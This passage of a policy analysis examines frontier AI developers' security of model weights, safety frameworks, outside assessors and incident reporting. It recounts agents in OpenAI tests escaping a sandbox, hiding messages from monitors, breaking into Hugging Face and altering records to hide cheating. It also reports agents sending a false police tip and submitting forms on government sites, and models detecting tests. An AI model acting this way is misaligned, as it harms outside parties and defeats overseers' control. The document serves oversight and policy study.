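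A team of two can't check itself, because the only person qualified to review one administrator's actions is the other administrator. The company would have to buy independent testing, and would probably also buy overnight monitoring and rent its computers from a cloud provider. That is sensible, but each supplier brings its own insiders, so someone on the small team has to check the suppliers' security. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required Anthropic to document how its standard would hold in a partner's systems.

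Any RAND level I assigned to such a team would be conjecture, but its gaps are in continuous monitoring and control of insiders, which are central to SL3. If ASL-3 protection really needed at least 15 people, a 30-person company would have to devote half its staff to it.

### Protection against states

A company has limited reason to pay for defence against a foreign intelligence service, because it would bear only part of the loss if its model were stolen. Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $1 billion and society as a whole, including the developer, $10 billion. A defence that cuts the chance of theft by ten percentage points is worth $100 million to the company and $1 billion to society. If it costs $500 million, the company won't buy it, although society would gain if it did.

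Developers can't buy some of the security they lack. Gekker and colleagues argue that states pose threats no single company can handle, and want governments to share classified intelligence with laboratories and invest in security measures that companies can't justify commercially. Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and could profit from some of the recommendations. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The argument about classified intelligence holds up despite this conflict of interest, since only a government can share it.

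Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies, according to the copy at learn-anthropic.pages.dev. Defence may also be getting harder, for three reasons that ai.rud.is relays from Anthropic's August report: new computing sites add more places to attack, better models help attackers faster than defences improve, and theft becomes more attractive as companies close off easier ways to get at an unguarded model.

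The strongest measures also slow research down. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks, with no ordinary connection to the outside, were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put off the matching physical security controls in favour of other work.

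In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach the top level. Public money would change the calculation in the example above, because the government could pay for the benefit that the company ignores. A shared secure facility would help more. Several developers could rent separate, isolated space in one publicly funded data centre, and each would pay a fraction of the full price for guards, hardened buildings and round-the-clock monitoring. Smaller developers would gain the most if they were given access.

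Such a facility would put several companies' models behind one perimeter, so a single breach could be far worse. Its operator would hold considerable power over who may train which models. The facility would also do little to stop trusted researchers from taking what they know elsewhere.

### Developers who publish their weights

Some developers release their weights for anyone to download. Nobody then needs to steal them, so a rule requiring the developer to keep guarding them would waste the developer's money. Supporters of open release add that it lets outside researchers study a model directly and small companies build on it without paying to train their own.

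The objection is that publishing a model's weights has the same effect as a theft, but faster and for everyone. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy acknowledges that it might be difficult or impossible for a model with published weights to pass the company's misuse tests, because users can probably remove its safeguards easily by further training. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a dangerous customer or add a new filter, but it cannot recall published weights once thousands of people have copied them.

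An open developer can't rely on security to prevent misuse of its weights once they are published, so it has to manage much of that risk when deciding whether to publish. It needs to test the model with the safeguards removed, because some users will run it that way. Until it decides, it needs to protect the weights as carefully as a closed developer would, because after a theft it could no longer choose to keep them private. It also has to protect its training code and data from tampering and isolate its test environments well, because a model under test can break out of a badly isolated one whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights.

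Open models also affect how much a closed developer's security achieves. A post on ai.rud.is criticizes Anthropic for restricting Mythos 5 to invited users while GLM 5.3, described as equally capable, is freely available. The post offers no test results for the comparison. If it is right, restricting Mythos 5 does little to keep its abilities from criminals, though it still protects Anthropic's investment. Even if it is wrong about these two models, a stolen model is still worth less to an attacker once a free one can do the same things, so the heaviest protection belongs around models that are well ahead of anything published. A small company that adapts a published model has few secrets to guard at the start, and two or three security staff may be enough unless its own training adds a dangerous ability.

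## Committing to test for dangerous capabilities and publish the results

Securing a model's weights protects against theft, but the developer has to test the model to find out what it could do in the hands of a paying customer. The developer sets out how it will test in its safety framework and reports the results in a system card or a longer risk report.

Twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025, but some signatories of the Seoul commitments had not. Stelling and colleagues name six that had published nothing, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The commitments carry no penalty for failing to publish.

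### From a named risk to a published result

A framework starts with a list of risks. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research appear most often, but the lists otherwise differ. Cohere's includes malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, but leaves out nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves because Cohere considers the research on those risks immature. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, such as whether it is plausible and severe, but they don't explain how the risks they leave out fail those criteria. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies commits to a process for discovering risks that nobody has yet listed, so a model can pass every test and still be dangerous in a way that nobody tested for.

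The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it must act. If a model can do a certain thing, its protections must reach a certain standard before release. The threshold should come from a threat model, an account of the steps by which someone could use the model to cause harm. Europe's Code of Practice calls for measurable thresholds, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so that one always remains to serve as a warning.

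Some tests are sets of expert questions. Others give the model a task, such as breaking into a practice network, or compare how people perform with and without the model's help. Testers should try hard to make the model succeed, which specialists call elicitation. They switch off its refusals and connect it to software tools, since a determined attacker might manage the same. A half-hearted attempt produces a falsely reassuring score. METR found a commitment to elicitation in seven of the twelve frameworks. Anthropic warns that its models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, so even with good testers, a low score could mean either that a model lacks an ability or that it is hiding one.

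Staff may use a model for months before customers do, so the tests need a schedule that doesn't depend on the release date. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promises to repeat its tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Anthropic's 2025 framework based its test intervals on both time and added computing power. Seven of the twelve companies gave little or no schedule, according to Stelling and colleagues.

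After testing, the developer decides whether to release the model. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders can decide without the group. Anthropic's 2025 framework left the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the framework. The developer then publishes a system card with the model. Since February 2026 Anthropic has also committed to publishing Risk Reports, which explain how its models' abilities, the likely threats and the company's protections fit together, and whether the benefits justify the risk that remains.

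### One risk from threshold to decision

Anthropic's framework of July 2026 keeps the threshold behind the ASL-3 standard, which is significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. Other developers describe much the same danger, but they don't all measure it against the same baseline. The table gives the wording that METR collected in December 2025.

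| Developer | Whom the model would have to help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" level | Novices with some relevant training, making a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources, in set scenarios | A world without generative AI |
| Microsoft, "High" level | People with a science education making a known weapon, or experts making a new one | Not specified |
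| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill, doing complex laboratory work | What they could do without the model |

The comparison in the last column can change whether a model counts as dangerous. OpenAI uses a fixed 2021 baseline, so a model that gives dangerous help will count as dangerous however many competitors offer the same help. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" the attack. If a competitor's model already gives that help, Meta's may no longer meet the threshold, even though the attacker can still get the help.

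Anthropic, for example, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, for this ability. METR reports that the tests included trials of how much the model helped novices, tasks in which it tried to automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and questions from LAB-Bench, a public set of biology problems.

The trials with novices match the wording of the threshold most closely. Suppose 20 out of 100 novices produce a workable plan using only a search engine, and 35 out of 100 do so with the model. The model has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, but Anthropic would still have to judge whether that is significant help, because its framework gives no figure. With 20 people in each group, the same rates would mean four successes against seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

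Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below the threshold and released it with its ordinary protections. In May 2025 it announced that it could no longer rule out that its next large model, Claude Opus 4, crossed the threshold. It applied the stricter ASL-3 protections without having shown that the model did. It is sensible to act on doubt when the tests are this imprecise.

Those protections are still Anthropic's plan for this threshold. They include classifiers (separate models that screen conversations for weapons-related content), exemptions for trusted users, and payments to outsiders who find a way around the screening. Once a model reaches the threshold, the decision depends more on whether the protections hold than on what the model can do. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely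 to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the weights. It also promises to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, but that promise sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed.

The most direct test is a trial with human participants, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, found that none had run one on the flagship models it assessed. Developers can still use question sets and automated tasks, but these show only what a model knows or does, so someone has to infer how much the model would help a novice.

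### Scoring disclosure, promises and practice

The most detailed check on the 2023 White House commitments is a 2025 audit of all sixteen companies that eventually signed. The auditors turned eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence about each company's flagship model as of 31 December 2024. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

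The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7 per cent. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because Forum membership was the main evidence for two of the indicators, but those two could account for at most 6.7 of the 33.7 percentage points.

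All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them, but only five published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams, so OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest scorers overall, failed that indicator.

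The audit gives two averages for the security of model weights, 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the body. The second is correct because it matches the published company scores. But it includes full marks that the auditors gave Palantir automatically because they did not consider it a frontier developer. If Palantir gets zero, the average falls to 16.7 per cent, so the abstract's figure probably comes from an earlier round of scoring. Leaving Palantir out gives 17.8 per cent, which is the fairest average for the other companies.

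This audit measures disclosure, not safety. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose it scores zero, even though some secrecy about security is sensible. A company can also score without doing anything, as Anthropic did when it got full marks for watermarking audio and images because its models produced neither.

Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the promises companies make in their written frameworks. Across 65 weighted criteria, the totals ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The standard comes from older industries that have had decades to develop their practices, so low scores are unsurprising. A company that copied the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54 per cent, which is a fairer target.

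The gap between the combined best practice and the median company is widest in governance, where they score 75 and 20 per cent. Developers don't need to invent much here, since banks have long had risk committees and internal auditors. The best commitments don't all come from the richest laboratories. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the leading five scored highest. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, came third overall with 24 per cent, although SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Smaller companies can evidently write good commitments, but keeping them costs more than writing them, and the scores don't measure which companies keep them.

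The Future of Life Institute tries to judge companies more broadly in its index. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, including tests for dangerous capabilities, harm already done and protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas each expert knew. They could weigh the indicators within an area as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

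| Company | White House audit | Framework score | Future of Life Institute grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | F |
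| Z.ai | Not a signatory | No framework | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not a signatory | No framework | D- |
| DeepSeek | Not a signatory | No framework | F |
| Mistral | Not a signatory | No framework | F |

The percentages aren't comparable across columns. OpenAI scores 83 per cent when a company gets a point for any adequate public evidence, and 33 per cent when it is measured against a mature safety industry. The ranking is more informative, and OpenAI and Anthropic lead in all three columns. One line of the index gives OpenAI a C+, but its average of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that a C+ represents.

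xAI failed narrowly, with an average of 0.65 when a D- represents 0.7. It has a framework, but the reviewers found no procedure in it that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release. They also found no tests of whether its models could automate AI research. DeepSeek and Mistral had published no framework at all. None of the three returned the institute's survey, which left the reviewers with less evidence about them.

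Returning the survey is also one of the 37 indicators. Another is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be controlled. A developer could test its models carefully and still lose marks on both. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The grades are best read as the informed opinion of a panel worried about that risk. However, anyone can check that Mistral has no published framework.

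Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source work. Its customers can download its models and add the controls they need, and it sees a danger in a few companies deciding privately what is safe for everyone. This is a serious argument about who should control a model after release, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised at Seoul.

### Vague thresholds and late tests

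Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds. Most use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is an exception. A model crosses it by producing a generation's worth of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

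Google DeepMind used to have a comparable figure. The second version of its framework gave AI progress at twice its 2020–2024 pace as an example of dangerous acceleration. The third refers only to substantial acceleration over historical rates. Anthropic defends vagueness by arguing that AI is developing too fast for a company to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This is probably true of some risks, and a badly chosen number could be worse than none. But outsiders can't check whether a company kept its word unless they know beforehand which result would stop a release.

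Enforcement could lead developers to weaken their written commitments. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will". xAI made that change before the law existed. Stelling and colleagues compared drafts of its framework and found that many firm commitments from February 2025 had become optional by August, including a promise to let outsiders test its safeguards.

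Late testing is harder to see from outside. OpenAI disclosed in its survey response that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. By then, staff and any system the model could reach had already been exposed to whatever the tests were meant to find. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing this, because no other company disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use. The index recommends that OpenAI assess internal risks first.

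Even a test finished before launch may come too late to change much. If the results arrive two days before a release date the company has promised investors, it might still be able to add a filter, but it cannot retrain the model, and everyone involved knows the consequences of a delay. Sometimes the public gets no results. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

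### Promises that change when they bind

Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published the month after the model's release, no longer contained those thresholds. xAI didn't explain the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether it removed the thresholds because it thought they were badly designed or because Grok 4 had exceeded them.

Anthropic's retreat was larger and much better explained. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, recounts that the company's first framework committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. In version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic no longer makes that promise unilaterally. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should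 do, and commits to the latter only where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

Anthropic's reason is that total risk depends on every developer, so if the more careful companies stop, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity, adds that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if its competitors did not make similar ones. He says readers mistook a revisable policy for a binding one.

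The argument is coherent, but every other developer can make it too. If each will stop only when the others do, none has to stop first. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before any competitor had forced it to. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw the same shift at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and one reviewer blamed Anthropic for weakening frameworks across the industry. I think the pattern matters more than who began it, since four companies with different owners and frameworks have moved in the same direction.

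Frequent changes also make a framework hard to follow. Anthropic's policy page lists four versions that took effect between February and May 2026, and a fifth followed in July. The company publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, so readers who take the time can see what changed. It also handles legal requirements such as California's in separate compliance documents, so the framework that the public debates is not necessarily the one a state can enforce.

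### Assessors inside the company

A system card reports tests that the developer chose, ran and interpreted, and outsiders may not be able to examine the model with its safeguards removed. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored included a commitment to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The Future of Life Institute found almost no independent review of safety tests in 2026, and noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay the people who tested their models.

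There had been some progress by then. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research, it saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Its updated review anticipated revisions to the published report, and METR expected Anthropic to make them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning that the models wrote out as they worked. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had removed anything else important to its conclusions.

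These were temporary arrangements. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the scheme to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks.

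OpenAI had promised something similar, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The main differences are in who controls publication.

| Arrangement | Access | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | One narrow subject | Must approve publication |
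| Anthropic, second tier | More information | Can require redactions, which the assessor may dispute in public |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Close to an employee's | No veto; can require redactions in narrow categories, which METR may dispute in public |
| OpenAI (four assessors) | An agreed scope for each | Can redact confidential information and request a delay |

The right to dispute a redaction is valuable because METR can embarrass Anthropic over an improper one by telling readers it was unjustified, even though METR can't reveal what was removed. A delay is harder to contest. If a new model replaces the old one every few months, a critical report that arrives ten weeks late describes a product that customers may already have stopped using.

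Neither company gave up control easily. Reuters had reported earlier in October that both wanted significant power over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic argues that some of the information is commercially sensitive and some could help malicious actors. Both concerns are legitimate, but the same information can be relevant to the risk. For example, an assessor who can't see a model's architecture may find it harder to judge how much of the model's reasoning is hidden from the systems that monitor it.

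Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, supports the scheme but doubts that six people can audit a frontier laboratory. They would have to read the internal reports, training records and test results of a company with thousands of staff, and also design their own tests. Krell expects them to find real problems where they have time to look but to miss others. He would judge the scheme by whether the number of assessors grows as the models become more capable.

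Bank examiners also answer to a regulator, which decides whom to send. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors and could presumably decline to renew an arrangement they found uncomfortable. METR works inside both companies, which helps it to compare them but means that two of the leading developers rely partly on one nonprofit's judgement. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have promised independent evaluations under the White House accord of September 2026. They will need assessors with the same rare skills, and smaller developers that want an outside assessor will have to compete with them.

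## Recognising an incident and reporting it to government

System cards and outside assessors mostly deal with what a model might do. When a model has already done something it shouldn't have, the developer's staff must notice it, judge how serious it is, stop it and decide whom to tell. In the summer of 2026 several frontier developers' models got into other organisations' computer systems during tests, and in some cases the developers took months to find out.

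### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October 2026 the American standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling such events. The agencies refer to AI as "super intelligence" or SI, the Trump administration's name for it. National Law Review describes the document as the first government effort to help companies reduce the risks from AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision.

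The agencies define an SI control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on a task, or the operator's means of keeping humans in charge. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident somebody attacks a computer system. An agent can cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or writing to strangers without being asked. The incident need not cause harm either, because an agent that gets out of a closed test environment has defeated a control even if it then does nothing.

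A control incident must be "uninstructed", which excludes cases where an agent obeys commands that a criminal has hidden in a web page, because the agencies treat those actions as instructed. The exclusion helps to identify models that depart from their orders by themselves, but the owner of a damaged system suffers the same harm either way. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, criticises this exclusion. It also objects that the guidance addresses organisations that train or test agents, when none of the outside organisations affected that summer was doing either.

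### From the first alert to the restart

Before an agent starts running, the operator has to define what it may do and where, because otherwise nobody can tell when it has exceeded those limits. Monitors then watch the model's reasoning and outputs, the software that connects it to its tools, the computer it runs on and the network around it. The agencies also suggest canaries, which are decoys placed where only an escaped agent would touch them. An agent may attack its own monitor, so the logs have to be out of its reach, and staff should treat anything the agent writes as a possible attack on the software that reads that output.

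Someone then has to judge how serious the alert is. The agencies recommend severity scores and regular drills. A developer might decide in advance to pause one agent if it tries and fails to reach the internet, but to pause every test of that kind if an agent steals administrator rights. Without such a rule, the person on duty has to decide whether a vague suspicion justifies stopping an expensive experiment.

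Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures could unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The agencies therefore recommend shutting down the affected agents automatically, pausing similar ones, and having staff cancel any credentials the agents have obtained.

Stopping an incident quickly can destroy evidence, since rebuilding a compromised machine erases the record of what happened on it. Operators should keep the model's weights, its intermediate versions, the test environment and time-stamped logs for as long as an investigation needs them. The logs should include actions that the safeguards rejected, because these show what the agent was trying to do. People should verify the key facts with help from models of a different family, since models closely related to the one under investigation might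 share its faults.

The developer should notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised, even if the agents used those systems only to reach others. It should also file any report the law requires, and then voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to CAISSI (NIST's testing centre) and the NSA's SI security centre. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that developers should share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

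Before restarting, the operator rebuilds from clean copies, repairs the flaws and checks that the monitors and shutdown controls work. It can replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. Incidents during training need extra care, because the repair can make the model worse. For example, if staff penalise a model each time a monitor catches it escaping, the model might learn to avoid the monitor and go on escaping.

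These practices are voluntary, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, so ignoring them could count against a developer in court.

### Three weekend alerts

The best-documented incident came three months before the guidance. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tests in which models find and exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. The agents got out through flaws in an internal server that supplied software packages, then used credentials left exposed online to enter Hugging Face and look for the answers to the tests. The timeline comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

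| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Reached the internet without permission and left messages for one another on the package server | An internal team noticed both |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server and probed the network | Responders investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Found the takeover, took the server offline and rebuilt it |
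| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and copied four private code repositories | Did not know |
| 16–17 July | | Learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face's announcement and asked whether it affected OpenAI's own data |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's internal systems in other test runs | Investigated a third alert |
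| 20 July | | Linked its agents to the intrusion, told Hugging Face and began shutting ExploitGym down |
| 21 July | | Disclosed the incident publicly |
| 26 August | | Published the technical report |

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a way into the wider network. They still advised that the run could continue. One likely reason is that hacking activity is expected during a hacking test, so an alert is easy to explain away.

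The events of late June meet the agencies' later definition of a control incident. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack practice targets, but nobody had asked them to take over the package server. On 8 May, an agent that could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task had tried and failed to break out through the same server. This was probably a near miss under the October definitions.

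The responders' findings from June did not reach everyone who needed them. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board, or grasp its importance, when staff rebuilt the server on 5 and 6 July. The rebuild fixed the flaws that staff knew about, but it did not address a habit the research model had picked up in training, where agents had sometimes been rewarded for using improvised channels. On 8 July agents set up a new message board by hiding messages in folder names.

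The agencies' advice to replay an incident before restarting might not have helped, because the agents got out the second time through a different flaw. A broader test, in which another model looked for any way out, would have had a better chance of finding that flaw.

OpenAI was also lucky in how it found out about the Hugging Face break-in. Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems set off the alert of 19 July, and those attacks were not part of the break-in. Without them, OpenAI might have had to wait to hear from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

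It is less clear who could have stopped the test in June. The on-call staff gave advice, and OpenAI now plans to decide who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart, which suggests this was unclear before. The company's new 30-minute rule for pausing tests is a clear improvement. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alarm.

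The company says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is believable but not very reassuring, because the June alert came much earlier than that. All three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came at a weekend. A developer that runs monitors all week but has experienced staff working only on weekdays could easily make the same mistake.

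OpenAI took several days to shut everything down after it knew about the incident. Staff blocked ExploitGym on 20 July but did not stop all training and use of the research model until 25 July. They had also missed another version of a related model, which they shut down on 29 July. A developer needs to know which agents it is running before it can pause "similar agents".

### The same break-in under three laws

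Companies below the laws' size thresholds mostly have no duty to report. OpenAI is far above those thresholds, so whether it had to report depended on how each law defines an incident.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from a loss of control or from theft of, or tampering with, model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
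| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's since the amendments of March 2026 | 72 hours |
| European Union, Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This follows from the wording of SB 53, because there was no reported death or injury and the damage was far below the $1 billion that makes a risk catastrophic.

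Only the clause on deception is open to dispute. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their own records to hide cheating. But the models were trying to fool automated graders, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers. The attempts it saw did not affect the records its monitors relied on. The state would also have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The officials' reading therefore seems correct, and the problem is that the law mostly applies only after someone has been hurt.

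Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted the earlier one, SB 1047. That bill required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own beyond what a user had asked, or if important controls failed, provided that the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The break-in would have been much more likely to qualify under that bill, although OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed whether it "demonstrably" increased the risk.

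New York's law did not apply because it was not yet in force. If a similar break-in happens next year, New York's shorter deadline will make no difference unless the state interprets the definition of an incident more broadly than California did.

OpenAI notified the European Union of the incident. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, lists cyberattacks among serious breaches, even if nobody is injured. A developer must report once it has good reason to suspect that its model was involved, even without proof. The duty to report might have been less clear if the research model had been the only one involved, because the AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale.

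OpenAI went public the day after it linked its agents to the break-in, faster than any of these rules required, so the deadlines were not the problem. Each deadline starts when a company learns of a reportable incident. If a 72-hour rule had covered what responders found on 27 June, OpenAI would have had to report by 30 June, eleven days before the agents entered Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, after they had entered.

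### A police tip and twenty visa applications

Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or testing, according to TechRadar. The article's author counts more than 80, including other documented cases. The article reports that about half of the incidents reached an outside party, including the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency.

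Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes models that exploited a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got round restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on what they could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins it had reported in July and September.

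Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary). It left the name and contact fields blank. The Philadelphia police disclosed the incident themselves on the day of Anthropic's report. Other agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August, according to a New York Times report that MeriTalk (2026) cites.

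These actions caused little damage, but a false tip in a murder case could easily have led detectives to question an innocent person. Such actions are also harder to detect than an attack, because security tools can detect an agent scanning a network for openings, but filling in a form is ordinary behaviour. Anthropic found the tip 72 days after the model sent it on 18 July.

Anthropic told the White House on 9 October, eleven days after finding the tip. That would have met a 15-day deadline but missed a 72-hour one, had either applied. TechRadar also reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and that Google took about four months to confirm one from May. Such figures can combine the time a company took to notice an incident with the time it then took to tell anyone. A legal deadline shortens only the reporting time. To notice incidents sooner, a company needs better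 logs and people to read them, or fewer opportunities for trouble. Anthropic chose to reduce the opportunities by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

### The White House demand

By then the federal government had a body to receive such news, the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October after six companies had signed the White House accord. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office.

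The Anthropic disclosures led to the task force's first action. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the task force told AI companies to report rogue behaviour and remedy it immediately. Ghaffary writes that officials said they now required notification of affected parties. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes a message in which the task force's leaders warned the companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

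It is unclear what would happen to a company that disobeyed. The accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding", and the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. It did formally adopt its charter, which Stan says started a 120-day period that would end on 12 February 2027. Michael is to build the reporting system. Two days after the meeting, Clayton cited the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting.

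That was still the position after the task force met the accord's signatories on 3 December. They agreed on dates for several safeguards, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. CNA's list of milestones does not include incident reporting.

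The task force has therefore demanded immediate disclosure without settling what companies must disclose. The government could use the definition in the October practices, but it would also have to decide how much a company must know before it has to report. On 19 July OpenAI knew only that something odd was happening on its own network. It did not connect this with Hugging Face until the next day, so a same-day report would have been nearly useless to Hugging Face.

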